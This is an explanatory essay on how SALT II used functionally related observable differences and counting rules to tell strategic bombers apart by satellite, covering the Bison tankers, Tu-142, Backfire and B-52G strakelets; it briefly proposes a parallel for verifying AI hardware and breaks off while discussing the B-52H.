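# Functionally related observable differences: designing weapons, and perhaps AI hardware, to be told apart by satellite

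## Why weapons that look alike are hard to count from space

A functionally related observable difference (FROD) is a physical feature, visible to a satellite, that indicates whether an aircraft can perform a mission that an arms control treaty limits. American and Soviet negotiators put the term into SALT II, an arms control treaty signed in 1979. Each government checked the other's forces mainly by satellite, and a bomber that carries long-range missiles may look the same from orbit as one that does not. An agreement to limit some uses of artificial intelligence could face the same problem, because two buildings full of identical chips look alike whatever computation runs inside them.

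### The weapons and the ceilings

The SALT agreements dealt with strategic weapons, roughly those the United States and the Soviet Union could use to strike each other's territory with nuclear warheads from far away. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket, usually kept in an underground silo. SALT II set the minimum range for an ICBM at 5,500 km, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1979). A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) has a similar role but is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is an intercontinental-range bomber, such as the American B-52, that a treaty lists or defines as a strategic weapon.

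By the late 1970s, counting these vehicles was no longer enough to measure what they could do. Many missiles carried several warheads that could go to separate targets, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). Bombers were about to carry air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), small pilotless jet aircraft with warheads, which let a bomber attack without flying over its target. A nose cone covers the warheads of a MIRVed missile, and a bomb bay can hide a cruise missile.

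SALT II limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, later 2,250, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Within that total, each side could have 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and bombers carrying cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km, of which no more than 1,200 could be missile launchers. On the day the treaty was signed, the Soviet delegation declared 1,398 ICBM launchers, 950 SLBM launchers and 156 heavy bombers (Federation of American Scientists, 1979). These add up to 2,504, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 250 to reach the lower limit. Of the ICBM launchers, 608 were for MIRVed missiles and 790 were not, and American analysts had to check that split without looking inside the missiles' nose cones.

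The treaty never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments nevertheless said they would observe the limits if the other did. Ronald Reagan abandoned the US commitment in May 1986.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own remote monitoring systems, mainly photographic satellites. A declassified RAND report for the US arms control agency defined the term as "chiefly reconnaissance satellites of various kinds". Other systems include antennas that pick up telemetry, the radio signals that carry performance data from a missile during a test.

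The United States insisted on some further form of verification in every negotiation on arms limits from 1946 to 1970, according to a declassified history from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites. Soviet leaders generally saw proposals for on-site inspection as a way to score points in world opinion, according to *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a 1985 book on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

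The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft in 1960, and its officials at first held that photography from space violated international law just as such flights did. They dropped the objection in 1963 and never explained why. SIPRI thought the most likely reason was that they had realised how much they would gain from their own satellites. The SALT agreements then protected "national technical means" of verification, which include satellites, without defining the term. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. American officials did not want a definition, because a full list would have revealed secret systems and a partial one might have left the unlisted systems unprotected.

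Reliance on satellites shaped what diplomats chose to limit. SALT I, in 1972, restricted launchers but not missiles or warheads, partly because of the limits of monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Satellites can see a silo, which is large and fixed, but not a spare missile stored in a warehouse. SALT II also limited what the weapons could do, so negotiators needed rules as well as satellite images. Treaties added on-site inspections only from the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

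### The type rule and how to rebut it

The main device was a counting rule called the type rule. If any one weapon of a type had shown a capability, both sides treated every weapon of that type as having it. For MIRVs, analysts watched flight tests, which are hard to hide, and noted which missiles released several independently aimed warheads. Every missile of that type then counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. Once a launcher had held or fired such a missile, every launcher of its type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. Satellites then only had to count launchers. The National Academies' reprint of the same *Treaty* shows that four Soviet missiles, the SS-17, SS-18, SS-19 and SS-N-18, had flown in both single-warhead and MIRVed versions by 1979. Under the rule, all four types counted as MIRVed.

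The rule is a presumption in the legal sense. It counts every SS-18 in its silo as carrying several warheads, without requiring anyone to believe that each one does. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the weapon's owner, who could otherwise exploit the other side's ignorance. The resulting count may be too high, but it will not be too low as long as observers see the relevant tests and can tell one type from another.

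The Soviet SS-16 was an ICBM that appeared to share components with the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that fell outside the SALT ceilings. If both had gone into service, American analysts would have struggled to tell them apart, so the United States sought and obtained a ban on producing, testing or deploying the SS-16. A ban solves the problem of look-alikes completely, but it requires one side to give up a weapon.

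Overcounting bombers could force a country to give up missile launchers. SALT II set a combined limit of 1,320 on launchers of MIRVed missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles, with at most 1,200 of the total being missile launchers. Suppose a country has 300 aircraft of one type and equips 100 of them for these cruise missiles. It could keep all 1,200 missile launchers if only those 100 aircraft counted, but if the type rule counts all 300, it can keep only 1,020. The country therefore has a strong reason to make the other 200 aircraft recognisably different, and the other side has a reason to accept the difference if it is a good one.

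The usefulness of a functionally related observable difference depends on whether the other side can see the feature remotely, whether the feature is tied to the capability in dispute, and how much time, money and visible work it would take to restore what the change removed.

A change to an aircraft can meet one of these three tests and fail another. Suppose the air force paints a broad white stripe on each bomber that it has not equipped for cruise missiles. The stripe shows up well in a photograph, but it has no effect on what the aircraft can carry, and mechanics could equip a striped bomber without touching the paint. Such a mark is an externally observable difference (EOD), which distinguishes two versions but need not affect what either can do. SALT II accepted EODs in some cases and required FRODs in others. If the mechanics instead removed the launch wiring, the change would directly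 affect the bomber's mission but would not show in a satellite photograph. Removing the bomb bay and closing the fuselage over it would do better on all three tests, but the aircraft could no longer drop bombs either.

How hard a distinguishing feature is to undo matters because of the standard American governments have set for verification. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have deemed a treaty effectively verifiable if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Malcolm Toon, the US ambassador in Moscow, applied much the same test in July 1979, in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). He told the senators that no agreement with the Soviet Union could rest on trust. He had withheld judgement on the treaty after the United States lost its monitoring facilities in Iran, but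 came to support it after briefings persuaded him that no violation large enough to affect the strategic balance could escape detection. By that standard, one refitted bomber hardly matters, but a feature fails if the owner can undo it across a whole fleet before the other side can notice and react.

SIPRI observed that type rules and visible differences both "derive from the inherent limitations of national technical means". Both are also cooperative measures, in which one state makes an effort to help a rival see something. SIPRI thought such measures fragile because they are among the first to suffer when either side loses interest in keeping the treaty.

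### What a satellite can resolve

How large must a feature be before a satellite can see it? Physics sets a floor. Light that enters a telescope of finite width spreads slightly, so a perfect point on the ground becomes a small blurred disc in the image, and two points that lie too close together merge into one. Wright, Grego and Gronlund (2005), in *The Physics of Space Security*, give the smallest angle that a telescope can separate as 1.22 times the wavelength of the light divided by the diameter of the mirror. The factor 1.22 comes from the diffraction pattern of a circular opening. Multiplying the angle by the distance to the ground, which for a camera pointing straight down is the satellite's altitude, gives the smallest separation it can resolve:

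resolution ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ mirror diameter

For green light of 0.55 micrometres, an altitude of 250 km and a mirror 2.4 m across, the sum is

1.22 × 0.00000055 m × 250,000 m ÷ 2.4 m ≈ 0.07 m,

or about 7 cm. The altitude is typical of the American KH-11 satellites of the 1980s. The mirror is an assumption, since the true size is secret; 2.4 m is the diameter of the mirror in the Hubble Space Telescope, and outside analysts commonly borrow it, as Hackaday's *Watching the Watchers* (2019) does for the KH-11. Pointing the camera sideways makes matters worse. At 45 degrees from the vertical the light travels about 1.4 times as far, and 7 cm becomes 10.

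Real pictures are less sharp than the diffraction limit allows. SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, another chapter of the 1985 book, estimated that a Hubble-sized telescope looking down from 200 km could resolve 10 to 15 cm on a clear day, enough to tell one make of car from another but not to read a number plate. Diffraction alone limits the resolution to 4.6 cm. Unsteady pointing could add about 1 cm, and air turbulence 5 to 10 cm. Later figures are similar. Wright and colleagues cited reports of 12 to 15 cm for American military satellites, and lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, put the KH-11 at better than 10 cm. No government has confirmed these numbers, but 10 to 15 cm is a reasonable working range.

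Commercial satellites record less detail. The six WorldView Legion satellites, launched in 2024 and 2025, record 34 cm of ground per pixel from 518 km, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. Height explains part of the gap, since even the 2.4 m mirror would resolve only about 14 cm from there. The operator, Vantor (2026), sells the pictures as "30 cm-class" and expects its first 20 cm-class satellites in 2029 at the earliest. Albedo, a Colorado start-up, launched Clarity-1 in March 2025 to take 10 cm pictures from very low orbit. Cars were just becoming visible in its pictures when the devices that steer the satellite began to fail again, and the company lost contact with it nine months into the mission, according to Albedo's *Clarity-1* (2026).

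An analyst needs finer resolution to identify an object than to detect it. An object darker or brighter than its surroundings can be detected when it changes the shade of a single pixel. To identify it, the analyst must see its outline and the arrangement of its parts, and each part must cover several pixels before it has a visible shape. In a manufacturer's table reproduced by SIPRI, detecting a missile site takes a resolution of 3 m, and identifying it as a missile site takes 1.5 m. A Soviet ICBM silo was 5 to 6 m across, so it spanned about two resolution widths at 3 m and four at 1.5 m. The table lists telling known types of the same thing apart as a further step, and describing dimensions and layout as a step beyond that.

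A treaty that counts some aircraft of a type and exempts others requires analysts to see fine details. At 30 cm per pixel, an aircraft 50 m long covers more than 160 pixels from nose to tail and is easy to recognize. Large attachments are visible too. European Space Imaging's *The Potential of WorldView Legion for the Safety and Security in Europe* (2026) presents a 30 cm image that shows different weapon loads and extra fuel tanks. But a 30 cm fin, the size of those that mark converted B-52H bombers, covers only one pixel, which an analyst could easily mistake for a stain or a shadow. A military satellite with a resolution of 10 to 15 cm would put two or three pixels along the same fin. That is still marginal, but more useful to an analyst who knows where the fin should be and has several pictures of the same aircraft. Outsiders with only commercial pictures would mostly have to rely on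 what a government told them.

Sharper images also cover less ground. SIPRI calculated that a Hubble-class camera at 200 km would fit a patch of ground only 800 m wide onto a frame of film, so analysts save such close looks for places they already have reason to examine. Bomber bases suit the method because they are few and well known. Cloud and the long winter nights of high latitudes can still block the view for weeks. Radar satellites work through both, but Wright and colleagues put the resolution of the American ones at roughly a metre, too coarse to show a fin. Optical cameras also cannot photograph anything under a roof. Under the type rule, an aircraft counts in full if the other side cannot see what makes it different, so an air force that wants the exemption has to leave the aircraft outside.

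## The SALT II rule for bombers and the Soviet aircraft it covered

SALT II dealt with bombers in Article II, paragraph 3. Most of the provisions that matter for telling aircraft apart are in the Agreed Statements and Common Understandings beneath that paragraph. Carter and Brezhnev signed these along with the treaty.

### Four ways to be a heavy bomber

According to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists site, an aircraft could count as a heavy bomber in four ways. It could be one of the listed types, which were the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev (known in the West as the Bear and the Bison). It could be a future type able to do a heavy bomber's job "in a manner similar or superior to" the listed ones. It could belong to any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km. Or it could itself be a bomber equipped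 for air-to-surface ballistic missiles (ASBMs), which are rockets of similar range released from an aircraft in flight. Neither side had any ASBMs in 1979.

SALT II defined a bomber as an aeroplane of a type "initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles". The US Air Force refuelled its bombers in flight from KC-135 tankers, and *Nuclear weapons* (Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, 1986) counted 615 of them. Boeing had built the KC-135 as a tanker, so it was not a bomber under the treaty and needed no visible feature to distinguish it from one. The Soviet Union's main tankers, however, had begun as bombers.

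### How an aircraft escaped the count

Under SALT II, every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber, whatever its owner used it for. The Fourth Agreed Statement allowed three exemptions, one for each assumption this rule might get wrong about a particular aircraft. An aircraft qualified for an exemption if it had functionally related observable differences (FRODs) indicating that it could not perform the mission in question. The four listed types needed only an externally observable difference (EOD) for two of the three exemptions.

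| What the type rule assumes | Difference needed to rebut it | For a B-52, B-1, Tu-95 or Myasishchev |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is a heavy bomber | FROD | FROD |
| It is equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km | FROD | EOD |
| It is equipped for ASBMs | FROD | EOD |

The First Common Understanding defined FRODs as "differences in the observable features of airplanes which indicate whether or not" they can perform one of these missions. It also required FRODs to be "verifiable by national technical means", which ruled out many real changes, such as removing the launch wiring inside an aircraft.

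Because of the words "whether or not", the feature could be on either the aircraft that had a capability or those that lacked it, so a government needed to alter only one group. If a feature was hard to see, the two sides could take "cooperative measures", such as parking an aircraft in the open for a time. These measures were optional under the treaty, so either side could decline the other's request for them.

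The test also depended on what an aircraft could do. A B-52 used only to train pilots still counted as a heavy bomber, because its structure had not changed.

### The weaker test for bombers already in service

The two governments accepted a mere EOD for the bombers they already had, and the figures they exchanged in Vienna, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), suggest a reason on the American side. The United States had 550 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and 496 of MIRVed SLBMs, which left room for 274 cruise missile bombers under the ceiling of 1,320. It had 573 heavy bombers, nearly all of them B-52s, and had already equipped three for long-range cruise missiles. If those three had caused all 573 to be counted as cruise missile bombers, the American total would have been 1,619, which is 299 over the ceiling.

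The United States could hardly give up the missiles to avoid this, because the Carter administration had cancelled production of the B-1, a new bomber designed to fly through Soviet air defences, and planned to use cruise missiles instead.

FRODs would have been expensive. American engineers would have had to alter every ordinary B-52 so that it visibly could not carry long-range cruise missiles, and the change would probably have prevented it from carrying some bombs too. An EOD only required the two groups of B-52s to look different. The United States later chose to mark the missile carriers by adding a fairing where the wing of the B-52G meets the fuselage.

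The Soviet Union needed the exception less in 1979. It had 752 launchers of MIRVed missiles and 156 heavy bombers, so even if every bomber had counted as a cruise missile carrier, the total would have been only 908. But it was adding MIRVed missiles quickly, having had 704 launchers the previous November. At the limit of 1,200 launchers, it would have had room for only 120 such bombers, fewer than it owned, so the exception protected its future choices. A visible mark on the American carriers would also let Soviet satellites count them.

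These motives are inferences from the numbers, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which studied the negotiating record, found something similar in the treaty as a whole. In its *Principal Findings* on monitoring SALT II (1979), it concluded that negotiators had usually given monitoring a high priority but had sometimes left provisions imprecise, because of trade-offs and because both governments wanted to keep some of their weapons programmes flexible. The committee did not name the provisions, but the exception for existing bombers fits the description.

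An externally observable difference (EOD) gave a weaker guarantee than a functionally related one. An analyst could tell from an EOD which bombers the owner admitted to having equipped with cruise missiles, but the owner could still secretly equip an unmarked one. SALT II allowed up to twenty long-range cruise missiles on each bomber of the listed types, so fifty unmarked bombers could have carried a thousand. The treaty still required functionally related differences for any new type of bomber.

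### Conversion, test aircraft and concealment

It was harder for a bomber to leave the count than to stay out of it. Article VI left the removal procedures to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body the two governments had set up in 1972 to handle compliance questions, but it required that a converted bomber have FRODs before it could leave the totals. This provision had no exception for the listed types. A B-52 that had never carried cruise missiles could therefore stay out of the 1,320 with an EOD, while one that had carried them would have needed a FROD to get out. The stricter requirement is reasonable because a former carrier may keep fittings that make it quick to re-equip.

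Bombers in storage, under repair or being converted all counted, so an air force could not reduce its total by taking them out of service. A bomber newly equipped for cruise missiles entered the narrower count when it left the plant or workshop, which was also when a satellite could first see the result.

Article VIII barred both sides from testing long-range cruise missiles on aircraft other than bombers, and from converting such aircraft to carry them. Because engineers may want to try out a new missile on whatever large aircraft is available, the treaty let each side equip up to sixteen aeroplanes for tests, which did not count towards the overall ceiling of 2,400. Here the treaty used FRODs in the opposite way, to distinguish the test aircraft from otherwise identical aircraft that could not be used for such tests. Without that rule, an American analyst who saw one Soviet transport release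 a cruise missile would have had reason to suspect every transport of the same model.

Aircraft other than heavy bombers that had served in such tests before 7 March 1979 could continue in that role for six months after the treaty entered into force, and after that only with FRODs. Each side also had to report how many test aircraft of each type it used, and could replace one only after losing it in an accident, dismantling it or destroying it.

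Article XV's ban on deliberate concealment applied to all of these provisions, but it did not require either side to change its existing practices for building, converting or overhauling weapons. The treaty specifically prohibited shelters only over missile silos, so an air force that had always refitted its bombers in hangars could continue to do so. Hanging a tarpaulin over a wing to hide a missing mark, however, would have been a violation. Analysts would see an aircraft enter and leave the hangar but not the work inside, so the difference had to be visible on the finished aircraft.

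### The Bison tankers

The treaty applied the full FROD test by name to one group of aircraft, 31 Myasishchev bombers that the Soviet Union was using as tankers. The Soviet Union agreed to give them, within six months of the treaty entering into force, FRODs indicating that they could not perform the mission of a heavy bomber.

American critics had worried about these aircraft for some time. *The Soviet Backfire Bomber*, a 1978 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, put the number of Bisons already converted to tankers at 45 to 50. It warned that the Soviet Union could turn them back into bombers once it had enough of the new tankers it was reportedly developing from the Il-76 transport.

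Earlier American estimates show how uncertain the division between tankers and bombers was. A CIA projection for early 1976 listed 50 Bison tankers, 30 Bison bombers and 105 Bears, a total of 185 aircraft. In 1979 the Soviet Union declared 156 heavy bombers, and the treaty mentioned 31 tankers. If the declaration left out the tankers, the total was 187, close to the CIA's figure. But if the number of Bears had not changed, about 51 of the declared bombers were Bisons, some 20 more than the CIA had projected. Perhaps the CIA had misjudged the division, or some tankers had been converted back into bombers.

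Thirty-one extra bombers would have enlarged the declared Soviet bomber force by a fifth. The Soviet Union would then have had to give up 285 weapons, instead of 254, to reach the limit of 2,250.

The treaty did not specify what the FRODs on the tankers should be. Closing up the bomb bay is an obvious candidate, but the bay is on the underside of the aircraft, hidden from a satellite overhead. A photograph taken at a slant might show a change in the outline of the fuselage, but not whether the bay doors still opened. To pass the test, Soviet engineers would have had to make a change large enough to see from the side or from above, or their government would have had to help the Americans see the change.

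It is unclear whether the Soviet Union ever altered the tankers. SALT II never entered into force, so the six-month period for the changes never began and the Soviet Union was never legally bound to make them. Both governments had said they would observe the treaty's limits, but a promise to stay under a ceiling does not clearly include modifying 31 particular aircraft by a deadline that depended on ratification.

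The Soviet Union did take other substantial steps to stay within the limits. In late 1986, when the United States broke the ceiling by deploying another B-52 with cruise missiles, a Senate aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* said the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to comply, compared with 48 for the United States. The Soviet total does not separate missiles from bombers, and it gives no information about the tankers.

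American photo interpreters were watching the Bisons. The CIA's *SAL-Related Activities Summary Report* (1980), the fifth in a series from the National Photographic Interpretation Center, has sections on the Bison, the Bear and the Backfire. The report also shows that satellite coverage could be incomplete. During the reporting period in spring 1980, satellites photographed 824 of the 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers at least once, or 59 per cent. A missed silo can be photographed on the next pass because it does not move, but a tanker may have flown to another base by then.

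The Bisons are therefore good evidence that two hostile governments could agree to apply a FROD to a named group of aircraft, but not that the method worked.

### The Tu-142

The Soviet navy hunted submarines with the Tu-142, which was developed from the Tu-95 bomber. The two aircraft look much alike, and under the type rule the Soviet Union might have had to count every Tu-142 as a heavy bomber or give it FRODs. Adding FRODs would have been awkward because the Tu-142 needed a weapons bay to drop torpedoes and depth charges. Closing the bay to show that the aircraft could not carry nuclear bombs would also have made it useless against submarines.

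In the Fifth Agreed Statement, the negotiators defined Tu-142s "in their current configuration" as a different type from the listed heavy bombers and exempted them from the FROD rules. The Soviet Union could keep improving them for hunting submarines. The statement also set no precedent for other aircraft, so the Soviet Union could not claim the same treatment for the next bomber it assigned to its navy.

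The exemption depended on the aircraft's configuration in 1979, but the treaty described that configuration only by its purpose. American analysts would have had to use their own photographs as the standard and decide when an improvement had turned a Tu-142 back into a bomber. In practice the two sides relied on a shared understanding of what the aircraft was for. This added no construction costs, but it left analysts very little to check in satellite photographs.

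### The Backfire

The Backfire, or Tu-22M, was a newer and faster bomber with two engines and wings that could swing back in flight. The two governments argued for more than four years about whether it was a heavy bomber. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, Colonel Stephen Croker's case study for a State Department seminar in 1979–80, traces the dispute. It was hard to settle because even a clear photograph of the aircraft could not show how far it could fly.

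American intelligence first saw a Backfire prototype on the ground at Kazan in July 1970. Early analysis gave the design an intercontinental range of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, roughly 8,800 to 9,600 km, but the first version fell short of that. In November 1971 a satellite photographed a changed version at Kazan, with longer wings and without the large pods of the original, according to The Space Review. Analysts could easily tell this version, the Backfire B, from the original Backfire A. They could guess from the new wing that Soviet engineers wanted more range, but they could not determine the aircraft's range from the photograph.

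A bomber's range depends partly on choices that don't change how the aircraft looks. It flies further at high altitude and with a light load. American estimates for the Backfire ran from 3,500 to 6,000 miles, according to a Heritage Foundation paper. Donald Rumsfeld, the former defence secretary, quoted in the same paper, held that Backfires could cover virtually all of the United States without refuelling if they flew one way and landed in a third country. Whether the ability to make such a flight made the Backfire a heavy bomber depended on how one expected the Soviet air force to use it.

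The aircraft's one visible feature that affected its range was a nose probe for refuelling in flight. The American delegation was in a poor position to emphasize the probe, because its own first estimates in 1975 had left out refuelling. Croker found that they did so because Washington wanted to keep its large tanker fleet out of the talks. Removing the probe might have served as a FROD, but a rather weak one, since the probe is small and hard to see from orbit, and mechanics could presumably refit it far more easily than rebuild a bomb bay.

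The American position on the Backfire shifted with politics in Washington. In 1973 Paul Nitze, who represented the defence secretary's office on the delegation, tried to have it counted as a heavy bomber, but Henry Kissinger told the delegation to drop the matter. In November 1974 Kissinger told reporters that the aircraft was not a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson then criticised the omission and wanted about fifty Backfires to count, and Kissinger let the delegation raise the issue in Geneva. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, doubted that this would work but told the delegation's head to try. The American draft treaty of March 1975 included the Backfire, which the Soviet draft of February had left out.

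Soon the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed about the Backfire's capabilities, and the chief American negotiator concluded that his case was weak. In May he ordered his delegation to stop trying to define "heavy bomber". A negotiating plan from November 1975, now in the Ford Library, proposed deleting the reference to the Backfire and leaving the aircraft without limits for the time being.

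The final treaty excluded the Backfire mainly through its wording. The list of heavy bombers did not include it, and the clause about aircraft "similar or superior" to the listed bombers applied only to future types. That limit was contentious. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had used almost the same words to argue that the Backfire should count. The type would still have counted as a heavy bomber if the Soviet Union had equipped it for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km. According to the Heritage Foundation, the missiles it carried in 1978 had an operational range of about 150 nautical miles (280 km).

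Brezhnev and Carter dealt with the Backfire outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement in which the Soviet Union called the Backfire a medium-range bomber and promised not to give it the ability to strike the United States, by in-flight refuelling or any other means. Brezhnev also confirmed that production would not exceed thirty a year, according to the record on the Federation of American Scientists site. Carter replied that the United States considered the Soviet commitments essential to the obligations under the treaty.

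Satellites can help to check a production rate, which is a large advantage over a promise about range. Analysts can watch the Backfire factory at Kazan and count aircraft at the bases that receive them. But the limit of thirty a year was not severe. By the end of 1985, when SALT II was due to expire, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires, more than all the heavy bombers it declared in 1979. The limit restrained the fleet's growth but did not settle its purpose. Croker called the Backfire "one of the most popular issues used by treaty opponents".

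### Was the rule too loose?

Critics also complained more broadly that vague terms favour whichever side is more willing to exploit them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) argued that negotiators deliberately wrote ambiguous language to accommodate different forces and competing interests, and that the Soviet Union then exploited it.

The main example came from SALT I, which limited "heavy" missiles without an agreed definition of "heavy". The United States defined it unilaterally as anything much larger than the biggest existing light missile, which was about 70 cubic metres. The Soviet Union never accepted this definition and later deployed the SS-19, at about 100 cubic metres, without breaking the agreed limits on silo size. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also cited the SS-19, and expected the Soviet Union to exploit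 any ambiguity in SALT II as far as it could.

The FROD definition is open to the same objection. It contains no list of acceptable features and no minimum size, and it leaves unclear whether an aircraft "cannot" perform a mission if a workshop could restore the capability in a week. The negotiators were more exact about ICBMs. They counted a missile as a new type if, among other things, its length, diameter or launch weight differed by more than five per cent from those of existing missiles. For bombers, they left the criteria for future types and the procedures for removal to the Standing Consultative Commission.

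Defenders could answer that the treaty still left the United States better off. The committee judged that American intelligence could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence, most of the qualitative limits, which are harder to monitor, with moderate to high confidence, and some provisions with only low confidence. It found that SALT II improved American monitoring overall, because without a treaty the Soviet Union would be free to conceal whatever it liked. It also gave the Commission some credit because Soviet concealment stopped growing when the United States pressed a complaint there. Ambassador Toon told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that amending the treaty to get better terms would at best reopen points already settled in America's favour.

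The comparison with the SS-19 is also flawed, because vagueness helped the owner in SALT I but works mostly against the owner under the FROD rule. SALT I allowed a missile that no agreed definition covered. Under the FROD rule, an aircraft of a listed type counts unless it has a difference that the other side can see and accept, so a Soviet government that wanted to keep 31 tankers out of the total had a reason to make the change obvious. The protection was weakest where the negotiators had relaxed the rule. Existing bombers needed only an EOD, which left room for secret conversions, and the Backfire started outside the count, so the United States had to prove that it belonged inside.

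## The B-52G and its wing-root strakelets

The United States used SALT II's exception for existing bombers on the B-52G. From the early 1980s, each B-52G that the Air Force equipped for long-range cruise missiles also received what it called strakelets, small curved extensions at the front of the wing where it joins the fuselage.

### What the Air Force added

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government spending for Congress, described the strakelets in *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982). It said they were aerodynamic fairings, which are covers shaped to smooth the flow of air over a joint. The United States had chosen them to distinguish converted B-52Gs from other B-52s. They also housed enlarged air inlets, which supplied more cooling air to the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles. GAO did not mention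 any benefit to flight, and B-52Gs had flown without strakelets for about twenty years.

GAO gave no dimensions, and AirVectors, an aviation history site, calls the strakelets only "small". Their position partly made up for their size, because a strakelet fills in part of the corner between the wing and the fuselage and so changes the aircraft's outline from above. If a strakelet was a metre long, it would have spanned seven to ten resolution widths in a military satellite picture with a resolution of 10 to 15 cm. Analysts also knew where to look.

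The cruise missiles hung from pylons under the wings, six on each side. Pylons were a poor way to identify a cruise missile carrier by satellite, because B-52Gs already used underwing pylons for short-range missiles and bombs. The wing also hides most of a pylon from above, and ground crews can remove it.

The Air Force first planned to convert 172 B-52Gs. In October 1981, after Ronald Reagan approved the B-1B bomber, it cut the number to 105 and kept the other 67 for bombing missions. The strakelets now had to distinguish two permanently different groups, rather than just show which aircraft had been converted so far.

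The final number was slightly lower, at 98 according to both AirVectors and Arkin and colleagues. A Defense Department paper attached to a November 1986 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* gives 99. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Retirement for B-52G* (1983) put the carriers at about ninety, but conversions were still under way. Arkin and colleagues counted 263 B-52Gs and B-52Hs at the end of 1986. Subtracting 98 marked Gs and the Air Force's 96 Hs leaves 69 unmarked Gs, close to the 67 in the plan.

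### What an unmarked B-52G could carry

The strakelets helped to cool the missile systems, so they were more closely connected to the missiles than a painted stripe would have been. They were still only an externally observable difference (EOD), because a bomber could carry missiles without them. The missile systems would have received less cooling air, but engineers could presumably have brought in more by a less visible route.

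Soviet analysts could trust the presence of a strakelet more than its absence. Every marked bomber took one of the 1,320 places under the treaty's ceiling, so the Air Force had no reason to mark an aircraft that was not a carrier, but it would have saved a place by leaving a carrier unmarked.

The two groups were also much alike inside. The Air Force was installing the Offensive Avionics System, a new set of navigation and weapons electronics, in all its B-52Gs and B-52Hs. It included a spare inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's position without outside signals, and spare computing capacity, so that a crew could still launch cruise missiles if the main units failed. GAO pointed out that the 67 plain B-52Gs did not need these spares and that omitting them would save $21.6 million. Air Force officials agreed that the aircraft could do without them, but objected that a second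 version would require new software and more flight tests, and that support and training would cost more without common equipment.

These were ordinary engineering reasons, and nothing in them suggests a plan to cheat. But the Air Force's approach meant that a plain B-52G would already have much of the electronics a missile carrier needed. Mechanics would still have had to add launch fittings under the wings and control equipment inside, but they could have done most of that work in a hangar. Once they removed the pylons, the aircraft would have looked like any other unmarked B-52G.

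With twelve missiles each, the 69 unmarked bombers could have carried 828, but the supply of missiles set a tighter limit. Production ended in October 1986 after 1,715 missiles, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Air-Launched Cruise Missile (AGM-86)*. Loading twelve on each of the 130 carriers that the ceiling then allowed would have used 1,560. The remaining 155 would have filled only twelve more bombers, even if the Air Force had set none aside for tests or spares. The missile stock therefore restrained a secret conversion more than the missing strakelets did, but Soviet satellites could not have counted missiles inside a storage building.

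### The sum that reached 1,320

The American total counted toward the ceiling rose by 272 between the signing of SALT II and the end of November 1986. The later missile figures come from Arkin and colleagues.

| Counted under the 1,320 ceiling | June 1979 | End of November 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 550 |
| Launchers of MIRVed SLBMs | 496 | 640 |
| Bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 3 | 131 |
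| Total | 1,049 | 1,321 |

The number of ICBM launchers stayed the same although the Air Force was introducing a new missile, the MX. The treaty counted silos, and the Air Force put the first ten MXs into silos that had held Minuteman IIIs, which also carried several warheads.

Submarines took up the space instead, because the navy had 144 more tubes for MIRVed missiles than in 1979. This reduced the room for cruise missile bombers from 274 to 130. The navy would have had even more tubes without the separate limit of 1,200 on MIRVed missile launchers. When a new submarine, the Nevada, began sea trials in the spring of 1986, its 24 tubes brought the total to 1,222. Reagan then had the navy dismantle two older Poseidon submarines with 16 tubes each, which lowered it to 1,190.

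The United States had 1,190 missile launchers, so the 130th cruise missile bomber brought the total to the limit of 1,320 and the 131st exceeded it by one. Without the exception for visible differences, all 263 B-52Gs and B-52Hs would have counted under the type rule, for a total of 1,453, and the United States would have had to give up 133 launchers or bombers.

The United States could have deployed the 131st bomber and stayed within the limit by dismantling one marked B-52G. It could also have scrapped another Poseidon submarine, which would have made room for sixteen bombers. Two of these submarines were due for overhaul that year, but Reagan's advisers unanimously recommended keeping both and making no compensating cuts.

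### How to mark a B-52H

After finishing the B-52Gs, the Air Force began converting the B-52H, the last version of the bomber. It had modified ten by early January 1986. The B-52H could eventually carry twenty cruise missiles, with twelve under the wings and eight on a rotating launcher in the bomb bay.

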